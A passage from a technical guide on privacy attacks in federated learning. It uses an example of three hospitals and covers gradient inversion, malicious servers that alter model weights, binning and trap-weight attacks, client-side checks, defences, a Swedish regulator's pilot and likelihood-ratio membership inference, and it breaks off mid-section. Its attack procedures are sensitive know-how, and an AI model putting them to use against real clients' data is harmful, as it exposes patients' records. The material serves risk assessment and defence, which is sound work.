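A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 numbers to guess. A *generative model* is trained to turn a short list of random numbers, its *latent vector*, into a realistic image, so an attacker can search over the short list instead. The attacker minimises the same kind of distance between gradients, but the guess **x** is now G(**z**), the generator's output for a latent vector **z**. The server can stay honest-but-curious, but it usually needs something beyond the gradient. Guo and colleagues sort the attacks by what the attacker adjusts:

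| What the attacker adjusts | What it needs | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| The latent vector of a finished generator | A generator trained on data like the client's | A similar image, not the original |
| The generator's own weights | A target model that uses the smooth sigmoid function in place of ReLU | An approximation of the original image |
| A separate network that turns gradients straight into records | A set of similar records to train it on | An approximation of the original image, of low quality |

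They conclude that generative attacks pose a minimal threat because of these dependencies. Bouros and Liavas describe two newer methods that tolerate a looser match between the attacker's data and the client's, though both still need outside data. That need protects the hospitals less if Hospital 2 colludes with the coordinator, because Hospital 2 can supply thousands of records in exactly the right format.

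Generative attacks are also easy to misjudge, because a generator trained on patient records will produce a believable patient whatever the gradient contains. Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *Robbing the Fed*, warn that strong assumptions about images can fill gaps with likely but unrelated content. Before treating such a reconstruction as a leak, a tester should check that it is closer to the real record than what the generator produces without the gradient.

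### Exact recovery from a batch

Some honest-but-curious attacks recover batches exactly by using the fact that ReLUs switch many neurons off. In the two-patient example, suppose four neurons give the ratios (5, 9), (2, 3), (3, 5) and (3, 5). Two different mixtures would hardly ever give the same ratios, so the repeated value is almost certainly a real record. *SPEAR++* (Bakarsky, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea. Each neuron's gradient combines only the records that switch it on, so the attack searches for the set of records that explains all the gradients with the fewest records per neuron. This problem is called *dictionary learning*, and there are good algorithms for it.

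These attacks handle batches of up to about 200 records, according to Diana and colleagues in *No More Guessing*, but only if each record has more fields than the batch has records. Photographs easily meet this condition because they have thousands of pixels, but tables rarely do. Bouros and Liavas add that enough neurons must be off, and that the guarantee does not carry over directly to networks with activation functions smoother than ReLU.

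Text is easier for an attacker to rebuild because every word comes from a known list. Bouros and Liavas describe DAGER, an attack on transformer language models that uses this list together with the gradients of *self-attention* layers, in which the words of a passage influence one another. Those gradients define a flat region that contains the vectors of the words in the batch. The attacker can check each word in the vocabulary and keep those whose vectors lie in the region. A newer attack, TIGER, combines such regions from several layers, which makes it more robust to added noise.

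Reconstructed tables are harder to check than reconstructed photographs, because a wrong patient record can look as plausible as a true one. Diana and colleagues describe the only earlier attack that dealt with this problem directly, by Vero and colleagues in 2023. It runs gradient matching on the same update 10 to 30 times from different starting points, and treats the quarter of the fields that vary least between runs as reliable. This is slow, leaves most of each record uncertain, and is only a rule of thumb.

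### Embedding tables leak without any inversion

Larger batches do not hide which rows of an embedding table a client used. A language model keeps one row of numbers for each word and looks up the rows it needs. A row that was not looked up gets a gradient of exactly zero, so the rows with non-zero gradients reveal the words in the batch, as in the simple word model described earlier. "Deep Leakage from Gradients", the 2019 paper on the matching attack, calls this leak "shallow" because it yields the words without their order. Shi and colleagues' survey describes attacks that recover the word vectors and then look up the matching words. One of these attacks then treats finding the words' order as an assignment problem.

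In a hospital, the unordered list of labels may be enough to reveal sensitive information. If the classifier has a row for each diagnosis code, the non-zero rows in the gradient from one patient show all of that patient's diagnoses. Adding patients to the batch adds non-zero rows and almost never removes any, so if the gradient from 1,000 patients has a non-zero row for a rare genetic disorder, the server can infer that Hospital 1 has treated someone with it.

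A shared table of entity vectors leaks in the same way, and for some score functions the server can learn more from the size of each change. Under TransE, the score of a triple depends only on **h** + **r** − **t**, so a training step on one triple moves the head and tail vectors by equal amounts in opposite directions. With the vectors from the first section, **h** + **r** − **t** for (patient 17, diagnosed with, asthma) is (0.6, −0.5). A step on that triple alone moves the patient's row by a multiple of (−0.6, 0.5) and the row for asthma by the same multiple of (0.6, −0.5). If these were the only two rows that changed, the server could easily pair the patient with the disease.

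The pairs are harder to identify in FedE because the false triples also change the rows of randomly chosen entities, and several passes of training obscure the pairs further. Even so, researchers have recovered individual facts.

### Servers that alter the model

A malicious server does not have to wait for a neuron that happens to respond to only one patient. It can build such neurons. Suppose it gives two neurons the same weights, (1, 1), and the biases −1 and −5, each followed by a ReLU. The first neuron is on when a record's fields add up to more than 1, and the second when they add up to more than 5. The record (3, 5) adds up to 8 and switches on both. The record (1, 1) adds up to 2 and switches on only the first. The server also sets the next layer to treat the two neurons alike, so that each record has the same error in both. With the errors from before, the server receives:

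| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records that contribute | Both | (3, 5) | (1, 1) |
| Weight gradient | (−1.0, −1.8) | (−1.2, −2.0) | (0.2, 0.2) |
| Bias gradient | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Ratio | (5, 9) | (3, 5) | (1, 1) |

The subtraction removes every record that both neurons share, and both patients come out exactly.

Fowl and colleagues built this into a layer that the server inserts at the front of the network. All its neurons measure the same quantity, such as an image's brightness, and their biases divide the range into *bins*. The server subtracts each neuron's gradients from its neighbour's to recover any record that is alone in its bin. It needs only a rough idea of how brightness varies across clients' images to place the bins well, and a small sample of similar images can provide this.

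With 156 bins in front of a standard image network, they calculated that an attacker can expect to recover more than half of a batch of 64 images perfectly. Adding bins lets the attack handle larger batches. If records fell into bins evenly and independently, about 1,440 bins would leave half of Hospital 1's 1,000 patients alone in a bin. A network for tabular data often begins with a large fully connected layer, in which case the server only has to change the numbers in that layer.

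The *trap weights* of Boenisch and colleagues differ from neuron to neuron. The server starts from ordinary random weights and rescales some of them so that each neuron is off for most records and quite often on for just one. Besides the images mentioned earlier, the attack recovered more than 65% of film reviews word for word from batches of 100. It also worked when clients took several local steps.

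*Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) separates records by the size of their gradients. A record that the model predicts correctly and confidently has an error close to zero, so it hardly contributes to the batch's gradient. The server lowers the model's confidence in one target class, so that records of that class dominate the gradient. If the batch has only one such record, the average gradient is close to that record's own gradient divided by the batch size, and the server can run gradient matching as though the client had trained on that record alone. Wen and colleagues report that this works on batches of any size without changing the architecture. Boenisch and colleagues object that it needs many updates from the same person, which a phone may never provide, although a hospital provides an update every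 round.

### A malicious server that can verify its results

Diana and colleagues designed their attack for tables, where the attacker cannot judge a reconstruction by eye. As the previous section explained, it relies on a server that changes only weights and on clients that do not check them. It also assumes that clients compute one gradient over all their data. The attack works like a search:

1. The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same random weights and spreads their biases over the possible range, which cuts the records into slices. It sets the later layers so that each neuron's influence on the output is a known constant.
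2. It subtracts neighbouring neurons' gradients, after dividing each by its constant, to get a *slice vector*, the sum of the records in that slice multiplied by their errors. An empty slice gives zero, and the server drops it.
3. In the next round it places more cuts inside each slice that was not empty, and changes the last layer's weights at random.
4. It compares the slice vectors from the two rounds. If a slice holds a single record, the vector is that record times some number both times, so it keeps its direction. If it holds two, their errors change by different amounts and the direction shifts. The server keeps cutting until the comparison shows that it has isolated every record.

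After isolating a record, the server divides by the matching difference in bias gradients to get the fields, then finds the outcome by a short search. Earlier attacks lacked this comparison, which lets the server identify correct reconstructions without seeing the real data.

Diana and colleagues tested this on a client with 2,048 records from a survey of Americans' incomes. Their attack recovered all the records in 11 rounds and had verified them all by round 12, with no false records. The best earlier attack needed 20 rounds, even when they gave it the ideal setting for its search, which a real attacker would not know. After four rounds, the earlier attack had nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, with no way to tell them apart.

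Their set-up is close to FedSGD as the three hospitals run it. Hospital 1 sends a gradient over all its 1,000 records in every round, but having that many records does not protect it from a server that can change the model's biases and request another gradient. A handful of the 1,000 rounds would probably be enough for the attack.

### What a client can check

Clients can easily catch an inserted layer, but altered weights are harder to detect. The weights in the two-patient example would look odd to anyone who examined them, because normal training does not give separate neurons identical weights. Carletti and colleagues developed four tests for such irregularities, which check how far apart the neurons' weights are, how many neurons are independent, how varied the individual weights are, and whether the biases are sorted or evenly spaced.

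Some attackers instead train the malicious weights, so the weights look ordinary. SEER, described earlier, does this, as does Geminio. With Geminio, the server describes the data it wants in words, such as "any weapons", and a model that links text to images helps it magnify the gradients of matching pictures. Carletti and colleagues detect these attacks from the model's behaviour. The client runs its own data through the new model and the one it trained last time. A sudden jump in the loss on some records points to Geminio, while a collapse in the size of the gradients points to SEER.

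The simulations used federations of 10 and 100 clients, and in certain rounds the server sent a fifth of the clients a manipulated model. The checks caught every attack across 22 combinations of attack, dataset and federation size. Their main weakness was false alarms, which were more common in the smaller federations. In two of the ten-client set-ups, clients rejected 34% and 24% of honest models. Looser thresholds cut this to about 4% and still caught nearly every attack, but at that rate a hospital would stop training needlessly about 40 times in 1,000 rounds. With 100 clients, the false alarm rate never exceeded 1%.

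The experiments used only images, and the attackers did not try to evade the checks. Fowl and colleagues had already suggested that a server could shuffle its bins and hide them among rows of random weights. Shuffling defeats the test for sorted biases. The test for independence compares the number of independent neurons with the number of neurons or the number of inputs, whichever is smaller. If a layer has 1,000 neurons and each patient record has 50 fields, 50 random rows are enough to pass, and the other 950 neurons can be bins. Those random rows would also raise the average distance between neurons well above the published threshold. The loss checks might still expose the attack, because a model rearranged this way would probably predict badly.

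When a check fails, the published procedure has the client stop training and notify the server. If the server is malicious, this notice warns the attacker, so the hospitals should alert each other instead.

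## Judging whether reconstruction would work in a given system

An attack that rebuilds one network's training images may recover nothing from a slightly different network, or from the same network twenty rounds later. Whether reconstruction would work in a given system depends mainly on the number of local steps, the batch size, the size of each record, the network's architecture and normalisation mode, how far training has progressed, and what the attacker already knows.

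Most of the evidence comes from four teams that tested gradient matching by an honest-but-curious server that sees each client's own update. Du and colleagues ran the leading attacks in many settings and concluded that they are "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". Valadi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for modern networks. By contrast, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* that their FedLeak attack works in realistic federations. Zhu and colleagues tested the two-stage attack from *Cracking Federated Privacy* and found leakage well into training. All four teams worked with images, so their numbers apply only loosely to the hospitals' tables.

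They score reconstructions in decibels, as before, and by *LPIPS*, which compares the features that a neural network extracts from two images and is 0 for identical images. Du and colleagues count any reconstruction with an LPIPS above 0.1 as a failure, while Fan and colleagues consider an image meaningless only below about 10 dB.

### Local steps

A client that takes several steps reveals only the sum of its gradients. Du and colleagues showed mathematically that, for a fully connected network, treating this sum as a single gradient pushes the reconstruction away from the true record, and that the error grows with each step.

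They then tested a client that trained on four images from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. An attack that searched over pixels scored 0.019 after one step, 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight. An attack that searched inside a generator scored 0.075, 0.095 and 0.198 after the same numbers of steps. When the client instead split its data into batches, knowing the batch size and other training settings hardly helped the attacker. After ten batches, the pixel search scored 0.143 with that information and 0.145 without it. A coordinator that supplies the hospitals' training software would therefore gain little from knowing the training settings, at least with this kind of attack.

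Fan and colleagues tested FedLeak with up to 12 local steps, which was one pass over a client's 200 images. On microscope images of lung and colon tissue, its score fell from 18.4 dB after one step to 13.6 dB after 12. Its LPIPS of 0.34 would clearly fail Du and colleagues' standard. Yet three volunteers judged that 20.4% of the rebuilt images showed much the same content as the originals, and leaking that share of patients' images would be a serious breach. The figure for an earlier attack was 0.35%.

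The clients' small learning rate, 0.0001, probably helped FedLeak. In the one-weight example, a gradient of 2 moves the weight from 1.0 to 0.8 at a learning rate of 0.1, but only to 0.9998 at 0.0001. The client then computes its next gradient at almost the same weight, so taking 12 steps on 16 images each is much like taking one step on 192 images. An engineer should therefore check how far the weights move in a round as well as the number of steps. In the earlier FedAvg example, the hospitals take between 100 and 600 steps per round, far more than in any of these tests.

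### Batch size and record size

Du and colleagues ran four attacks on an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18), with batches of 1 to 100 images between 32 and 512 pixels wide. The client took a single training step. The attacks worked well on images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30, but worked poorly with larger images or batches.

Small details were harder to recover than overall appearance. With full-size photographs, the attacks could recover the outline of a clock but not the time it showed, and the background of a picture but not the numbers or text in it. In a medical scan, the private information may be this kind of detail, so a good overall score can overstate the leak.

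Zhu and colleagues recovered single face photographs at 21.6 dB but batches of eight at only 16.5 dB, and for batches of 16 or more their attack was no better than the best earlier one. FedLeak worked on larger batches, and Fan and colleagues report 22.2 dB for photographs of skin lesions and 16.1 dB for the tissue images at a batch size of 64. *MAGIA* (2025) also reports rebuilding several images from large batches without outside information, by testing random subsets of the batch.

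Du and colleagues proved that if the records in a batch contain more numbers than the model has parameters, at least one other batch gives exactly the same gradient, so the gradient alone cannot identify the batch. Fan and colleagues reply that image models have far more parameters than a batch has pixels. For example, a 10-layer residual network for handwritten digits has about 4.9 million parameters, 48 times the number of pixels in a batch of 128 images.

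Reconstruction might not work against the hospitals' classifier. With 50 fields and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the classifier has 5,201 parameters, while Hospital 1's 1,000 patient records contain 50,000 numbers, so one gradient over all the patients cannot determine the records. But in ten rounds the coordinator would collect 52,010 numbers computed from the same patients. The four teams attacked one round at a time, and Valadi and colleagues leave correlations between rounds to future work, so the hospitals shouldn't rely on a single gradient having too few numbers.

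### Architecture and the feasibility probe

Du and colleagues found that *skip connections*, shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it, make reconstruction easier because they pass more information about the input into the gradient. Removing any one of them from a residual network weakened the attack, especially when the connection was near the input. Small design changes also affected the attack, which scored 0.004 on a small convolutional network. Removing a layer that shrinks the image gave a perfect reconstruction, while reducing the filters from 3 by 3 pixels to 1 by 1 gave a score of 0.151.

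A failed attack is ambiguous, since the gradient may not contain enough information or the search may have got stuck. Valadi and colleagues devised a cheaper test that helps separate the two, the *feasibility probe*. It requires the real image, so a client can use it to test its own system, but an attacker cannot use it:

1. Compute the gradient **g*** that the client would send for a real image **x***.
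2. Pick a random noise image **x**₀ and mark points on the straight line from noise to image, **x**(α) = (1 − α)**x**₀ + α**x***. For a record (3, 5) and noise (1, 1), the halfway point is (2, 3).
3. At each point, measure how much a small step towards the real image reduces the mismatch between its gradient and **g***. Do the same for ten random steps of equal length.
4. Count how often the best random step beats the step towards the image, and average this over the first 90% of the line. The result is ν.

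The mismatch guides a search towards the real image when ν is near 0, but gives it no useful direction when ν is near 1. The probe takes about 4,000 gradient computations, whereas one attack takes some 10,000 iterations, each needing more computation, or about 100,000 if the attacker also tunes the settings. Valadi and colleagues hope to develop the probe into a score that engineers and regulators could compute before deployment.

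In the tests, every network that the probe flagged as having no useful direction resisted reconstruction. A low ν does not prove that a network is vulnerable, however. Two networks adapted to small images, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, had ν of 0.09 and 0.01 and still resisted. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, ν was 0 for every model, including the ones that resisted, so the probe is no use at that size.

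For those larger images they ran full attacks on five modern classifiers, using a single image, known labels and a single training step. Only the attack on Swin-T, a network that processes an image in patches, recovered recognisable structure, and with a second image it produced only noise. Swin-T's successor, SwinV2-T, resisted at full size but leaked completely when adapted to 32-pixel images, so a test on a scaled-down model can be a poor guide to the full-size one.

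Valadi and colleagues also started attacks from the real image mixed with increasing amounts of noise. With Swin-T and SwinV2-T on small images, the attack recovered the image from every starting point. With the resistant models, the reconstruction was about as close to the real image as the starting point was. With MaxViT-T, for example, LPIPS worsened from 0.014 to 0.131 as the starting point got noisier.

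### Normalisation mode

*Batch normalisation* rescales the values inside a network by subtracting an average and dividing by a measure of spread. In *training mode*, the network computes both from the current batch. In *inference mode*, it uses fixed running averages from earlier batches. Valadi and colleagues found that training mode usually hinders reconstruction, because the gradient also depends on the statistics of the image the attacker is trying to recover. The standard ResNet-18 resisted reconstruction in training mode but leaked in inference mode. A version with the same depth and width that normalises before each convolution, rather than after, leaked even in training mode.

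They also ran what they describe as the first reconstruction tests on *object detectors*, networks that locate and name the objects in an image. They used a batch of one image and assumed the attacker knew the labels.

| Detector | ν in training mode | ν in inference mode | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-nano | 0.97 | 0.00 | Noise in training mode, faint but visible structure in inference mode |
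| RetinaNet | 0.88 | 0.68 | Noise in both |
| DETR | 0.91 | 0.91 | Noise in both |

Engineers do not normally train YOLOv8-nano in the setting where it leaked. They do usually fine-tune RetinaNet and DETR with fixed averages, but the attack failed on both. In the YOLOv8-nano test, the mismatch changed by only about 10⁻¹⁰ along the whole line, so the attack produced a blank image in ordinary single precision. A tester using that precision would have wrongly concluded that the system was safe.

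The running averages also leak information if clients share them. By default, the new average is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the batch's own average. The server sent out the old value, so it can calculate the batch's average. If it sent 2.0 and got back 2.3, the batch's average was 10 × 2.3 − 9 × 2.0 = 5.0. Earlier attacks used the 2.3 without this correction. Valadi and colleagues' exact calculation, which works when the client takes one training step, improved reconstructions of 16-image batches from the leaky ResNet-18 from 0.030 to 0.054 in structural similarity, where identical images score 1. Withholding the averages did not solve the problem, because reconstructions using estimates from similar public images still scored 0.040.

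For tabular data, these averages can themselves be sensitive. If the hospitals' classifier normalises the raw fields first, the same arithmetic gives the average age of the patients in a batch, without any reconstruction. Du and colleagues point out that clients can keep the averages local.

### Training stage

Gradient matching gets harder as a model improves. Du and colleagues attacked nine image networks in each of 100 training rounds, and for one, VGG-11, the reconstruction score stayed below 10 dB after about 15 rounds. They link this to the gradient, which in a well-trained model changes sharply and erratically when the image changes slightly. This makes the search for a matching image more likely to get stuck. They conclude that attacks work only in the early stages of training.

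The other two attack papers contradict that conclusion. Zhu and colleagues recovered facial features from single photographs at several stages of training, including from a finished model with 77% test accuracy. Fan and colleagues attacked at intervals up to round 10,000 and saw little change in effectiveness after the first few rounds. Starting from weights pre-trained on public images weakened the attack slightly. In the first round, with batches of 32 tissue images, FedLeak scored 17.7 dB against pre-trained weights and 19.6 dB against random ones.

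The hospitals should treat the first rounds as the most dangerous, but they should keep every protection running from the first round to the last. A hospital that joins late may also be at risk.

### What the attacker knows beforehand

Du and colleagues tested attacks in which the attacker's outside data did not resemble the client's. A generator trained on ordinary photographs did much worse on textures, paintings and cartoons. Fan and colleagues compared FedLeak, which uses no outside data, with two attacks that had access to the client's data distribution. On batches of 16 skin images, FedLeak scored 23.4 dB, while the other two scored 11.8 and 14.5 dB.

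Valadi and colleagues gave their attacker no trained generator or similar learned knowledge, and they warn that their conclusions do not cover attackers who have it. They cite an earlier attack, GradViT, which used a pre-trained network's statistics to rebuild full-size images from a type of network that resisted attack in their own tests. Their results cover only images, assume a server that does not tamper with the model, and use one target image per setting. They also say their conclusions do not cover common medical-imaging systems, because small networks with low-resolution images resemble the ones that leaked, so their reassurance is especially weak for a hospital consortium.

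### Where the results conflict

| Study | Training by the client | What counts as a leak | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 1 to 10 steps on small images, or one step on up to 100 images | LPIPS of 0.1 or less | Attacks fail after a few steps, on large images or late in training |
| Valadi and colleagues | One step, mostly on one image | Recognisable content, judged partly by eye | Standard modern networks resist, apart from Swin-T with one image |
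| Fan and colleagues | 1 to 12 steps, in batches of 16 to 64 | Above about 10 dB, plus human judgement | A fifth of images recognisable after 12 steps |
| Zhu and colleagues | Mostly one step on one image, with batches of up to 32 | Decibels, LPIPS and visual inspection | Strong on single images, with rapid decline as batches grow |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a leak. Fan and colleagues' reconstructions after 12 steps are poor by Du and colleagues' measure but alarming by the volunteers' judgement, and both assessments can be correct. Zhu and colleagues agree with the sceptics that leakage falls quickly with larger batches and more local steps, but think clients that compute little per round, such as phones, are most at risk.

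FedLeak's scores are harder to reconcile. Fan and colleagues report 18.4 dB for batches of 16 tissue images. Zhu and colleagues ran FedLeak in a common test framework and got 12.8 dB on single images from the same collection, which should have been easier. Their network was a randomly initialised 18-layer one instead of a pre-trained 10-layer one, but this should have raised the score, because Fan and colleagues found that deeper networks and random weights make the attack stronger. The gap therefore probably comes from the implementation or the evaluation protocol. An engineer testing a system with FedLeak should run both the original code and the reimplementation.

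The teams also disagree about why gradient matching fails. Fan and colleagues took noisy images produced by an older attack and found that their gradients differed from the true ones by 0.15 to 0.2. Adding visible noise to the true image changed its gradient by less than 0.1, so the older attack had stopped well short of a match. They blame a poor search and think the true image is usually the only solution. Valadi and colleagues instead attribute the failures to a lack of usable information in the gradients. But their probe tests whether the gradient mismatch guides a search that starts from noise. The true image could be the only solution even if such a search cannot find it, and a better search method might.

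### Defences without a proof

A client can alter its update before sending it, to try to disrupt the attack. *Pruning* (or sparsification) sets some entries to zero, usually the smallest. *Quantisation* rounds each entry to one of a few values, such as four if each entry is stored in two bits. Other methods disturb the features that the network's layers compute. All of these take little computation, and some also reduce the amount of data sent, but none guarantees a limit on what any possible attacker could learn.

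Du and colleagues tested four such methods with 100 clients and found that most stopped the strongest attacks while reducing accuracy by no more than 30%, the largest loss they counted as acceptable. A hospital would hardly tolerate a loss that large in a classifier that estimates patients' risk, but two-bit quantisation on ResNet-18 reduced accuracy by no more than 5%. Clipping gave almost no protection, which makes sense for attacks that compare directions, because clipping shortens a gradient without changing its direction. It also leaves the ratio from the previous section unchanged. Halving (−1.2, −2.0) and −0.4 gives (−0.6, −1.0) and −0.2, and dividing the first by the second still gives (3, 5).

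Fan and colleagues tested quantisation and three more targeted methods against FedLeak. When clients took one step, only quantisation brought the score below 10 dB, but accuracy fell to 10%, worse than guessing among the five tissue classes. They tested 32, 16, 8, 4 and 1 bits but not the 2 bits that worked for Du and colleagues, so the results are not directly comparable. With 12 steps, the defences could reach 10 dB at about 50% accuracy. Taking more local steps gave a better trade-off, as going from 1 to 12 steps cut the score from about 18 to 13.5 dB and lowered accuracy by only five percentage points. Du and colleagues similarly recommend more local training, or mixing public records into the client's data.

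A defence may leak data even if its inventors call it provable, as they did with *Soteria*, which perturbs the features inside a network. Zhu and colleagues found noticeable leakage from single face photographs when Soteria pruned up to 70% of the entries, and found the same with ordinary pruning. A third method, OUTPOST, protected better but weakened as training progressed.

Sharing only part of a model protects a client's data only if the client withholds the part that reveals it. Du and colleagues attacked the gradient of one block of GoogLeNet, an image network. The block held only 2.27% of the parameters, but the reconstruction scored 0.088, better than the 0.205 they got from the whole gradient, because the smaller matching problem was easier to solve. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025) study recommendation systems in which each user's embedding stays private, and note in *Twice the Gradient,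 Twice the Privacy Risk in Federated Learning?* that reconstruction becomes inaccurate when the attacker cannot see such parameters. For the hospitals' classifier, the first layer is the most important one to withhold. If each hospital kept that layer to itself, dividing the next layer's gradients would give the first layer's outputs, not the patient's record.

Fan and colleagues propose two defences. Clients could encrypt only the largest 80% of gradient entries, which would cut encryption overhead by about a fifth. Or a client could add large noise to its update and send the opposite noise to another client to add to its own, so that the two cancel in the sum. The second defence fails if the partner colludes with the server, which is a real concern among three hospitals. In their tests, adding updates together before they reached the server worked well. FedLeak weakened sharply when the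 sum covered two clients and failed when it covered three clients and 576 images.

### Testing a defence against an attacker who knows about it

A defence can defeat an existing attack for trivial reasons. Suppose Hospital 1 trains on the patient (3, 5) and prunes its update by setting the smallest in magnitude of the three numbers to zero. The server receives (−1.2, −2.0) for the weights and 0 for the bias. The existing attack fails because it divides by the bias value. An attacker who knows about the pruning can ignore the bias and use the weight values to find that the two fields are in the ratio 3 to 5. If the first field is the patient's age band and the attacker knows it, they can calculate the second.

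An *adaptive attack* is designed with the defence in mind. The tester works out what information the defence leaves intact and rewrites the attack to use only that. Against pruning, the attack can skip the positions the client did not send when it compares gradients. Against noise, it can use a generator to favour realistic records. In *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*, Meng, Huang and colleagues observe that earlier attacks do much worse on noisy gradients. They use an image generator to overcome this.

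FedLeak undermines pruning in a similar way. It matches only the half of the gradient with the largest entries, because Fan and colleagues found that these depend most on the input. The attack did about as well with only the top 20% of entries as with the full gradient, and very badly with only the bottom 20%. Standard pruning deletes the small entries and keeps the large ones this attack uses.

Du and colleagues did include one attack designed for altered gradients, ROG. In Fan and colleagues' undefended tests with 12 steps, ROG produced recognisable images only 0.35% of the time, against 20.4% for FedLeak, so a defence that stopped ROG may have stopped only a weak attack. Zhu and colleagues' results against pruning are likewise a minimum estimate of the danger, because they did not design their attack to defeat pruning. The hospitals should have someone who knows exactly how the defence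 works try to break it, with as much time and computing power as a real attacker would have. Even if that person fails, a better attack could appear later, and the hospitals cannot take back updates they have already sent. When noise comes with a mathematical guarantee, that guarantee also holds against later attacks.

### The Swedish hospital pilot

Valadi and colleagues cite the Swedish readmission project mentioned earlier as an example of the harm that unclear risk assessments can do, and describe the regulator's concern as gradient inversion. The regulator, the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY), gave a different reason in its own account, *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023) ("Federated machine learning between two healthcare providers").

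The two providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, planned to train on fields such as sex, age and length of stay, and to exchange weights through a central server. The project used no real patient data. In a pilot of its advisory service in autumn 2022, IMY examined whether this exchange would disclose one provider's personal data to the other. It treated the other provider, not the server, as the attacker.

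IMY describes two attacks. In membership inference, one provider trains a second model to recognise how the shared model responds to patients it was trained on, then uses it to test whether particular patients were in the training data. In *model inversion*, the provider starts with an invented patient and changes the fields until the shared model predicts readmission with a probability near 1. IMY treats the resulting patient as probably part of the training data, but this inference is weak because a good model also gives high scores to very ill patients it was not trained on. The providers estimated that an attack would take specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks' work.

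IMY concluded that obtaining the other party's data would be "possible, albeit cumbersome", as its English summary puts it. The exchange could therefore count as a disclosure of patient data, which needs a legal basis and is generally subject to secrecy rules in Sweden. IMY did not decide whether an exception to secrecy applied, and stressed that the finding did not extend to all forms of federated learning. IMY reported no measured success rate for either attack. The finding shows that a regulator may treat shared weights as personal data because an attack is plausible, even if no one has demonstrated it.

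With only two participants, each hospital can work out the other's weights exactly by the subtraction described earlier, then try gradient inversion without controlling the server. IMY did not discuss this easier route to the other hospital's update. The image studies do not show how well it would work on a table of patients. Many training passes between uploads would make it harder, but *No More Guessing* disputes the common belief that tables are less vulnerable, although its own attack requires a server that alters the model.

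According to Valadi and colleagues, Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided organisations assess the specific risks. *A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis* (2025) proposes another Swedish test of secure aggregation and differential privacy, using synthetic data for the technical work. It asks for guidance on whether the encrypted partial results that hospitals send under secure aggregation still count as personal data.

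## Testing whether a record or a group trait can be inferred

The Swedish regulator gave no figure for how often membership inference would succeed, but the three hospitals can measure this on their own classifier. The attacker starts with a complete candidate record, including the outcome. If the attacker can tell that the model was trained on that record, they learn that the person was a patient at one of the three hospitals. On a knowledge graph, the candidate is a single triple, and researchers call the attack triple inference.

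### Why training records stand out

Training lowers the loss on the training records, and improves predictions for anyone else only as a side effect. Suppose two similar patients both returned as emergencies, but only the first is in the training data. The classifier gives the first patient a 0.98 probability of returning and the second 0.70. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, which is 0.02 for the first patient and 0.36 for the second. The output neuron's error is the probability minus 1, which is −0.02 for the first and −0.30 for the second. Every entry of a record's gradient is a multiple of that error, so the first patient's gradient is usually much closer to zero.

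In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) found that, in a network trained on shopping records, the gradients of records in the training data (members) shrank over successive training passes, while those of non-members did not. On one image classifier, an attack that used gradients guessed membership correctly 74.3% of the time, compared with 67.7% for an attack that used only the model's predictions.

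### The loss threshold

The simplest test labels a record as a training member if the model's loss on it falls below a fixed threshold. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tried this on a network trained on half of the CIFAR-10 photographs, with the other half as non-members. The test was right 60% of the time overall. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which should be the most likely members, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest loss, every image was a non-member, so the test could rule images out but could not reliably identify members.

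A low loss on a record is evidence that the model trained on it only if the loss would have been higher without it. Some records are easy to predict even if the model never saw them. For example, a healthy 30-year-old with a broken wrist will probably not return to hospital as an emergency, and a classifier that predicts emergency readmissions will predict that confidently whether or not it trained on this patient.

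### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues therefore compare each record with itself. Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, works like this:

1. Gather data similar to the target's and train many *shadow models* in the same way as the target, half of them with the candidate record and half without.
2. Take the probability p that each shadow model gives the candidate's true outcome, and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)). These values roughly follow a bell curve, which the probabilities do not.
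3. Fit one bell curve to the values from the models trained with the record and another to the rest.
4. Compute the same value for the target model. Divide the height of the "with" curve at that point by the height of the "without" curve, and accuse if the ratio is above a threshold.

Suppose the hospitals' classifier gives each of two patients' true outcomes a probability of 0.98, which is a logit of 3.89. The first patient has a rare combination of diagnoses. Shadow models trained with that record average 4 and those trained without it average 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, so the likelihood ratio is about 6 in favour of membership. The second is the patient with the broken wrist, whose averages are 4.0 and 3.9, so the ratio is about 1 and gives no evidence either way. A loss threshold would treat the two patients identically because the classifier's loss is the same for both.

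An *offline* version, which takes less computation, trains every shadow model in advance without the candidate, then estimates how often a non-member would score as high as the candidate does on the target model. For the patient with rare diagnoses, the estimate is about 3%.

The *true-positive rate* is the share of members the attacker finds, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of non-members the attacker wrongly identifies as members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker found none of the CIFAR-10 members with the loss threshold, 7.1% with the offline attack and 8.4% with the full attack. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, the attacker found 27.6% with the full attack. The most exposed records were unlike the rest of the data, such as deliberately mislabelled photographs.

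LiRA worked equally well when the shadow models' data did not overlap with the target's, but data from a different source weakened it. A partner hospital is well placed to run LiRA because it has similar patients and knows how the model is trained. Other attackers may have too little data. In the genomics red-team exercise in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Bertoli, 2026), the attacker had at most 95 possibly relevant records per client, too few for shadow models.

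### Why 80% can mean 4%

Suppose an attack flags 80% of members and 20% of non-members as members. On a balanced test of 100 members and 100 non-members, it flags 80 members and 20 non-members, so its *precision*, the share of flagged people who are members, is 80%.

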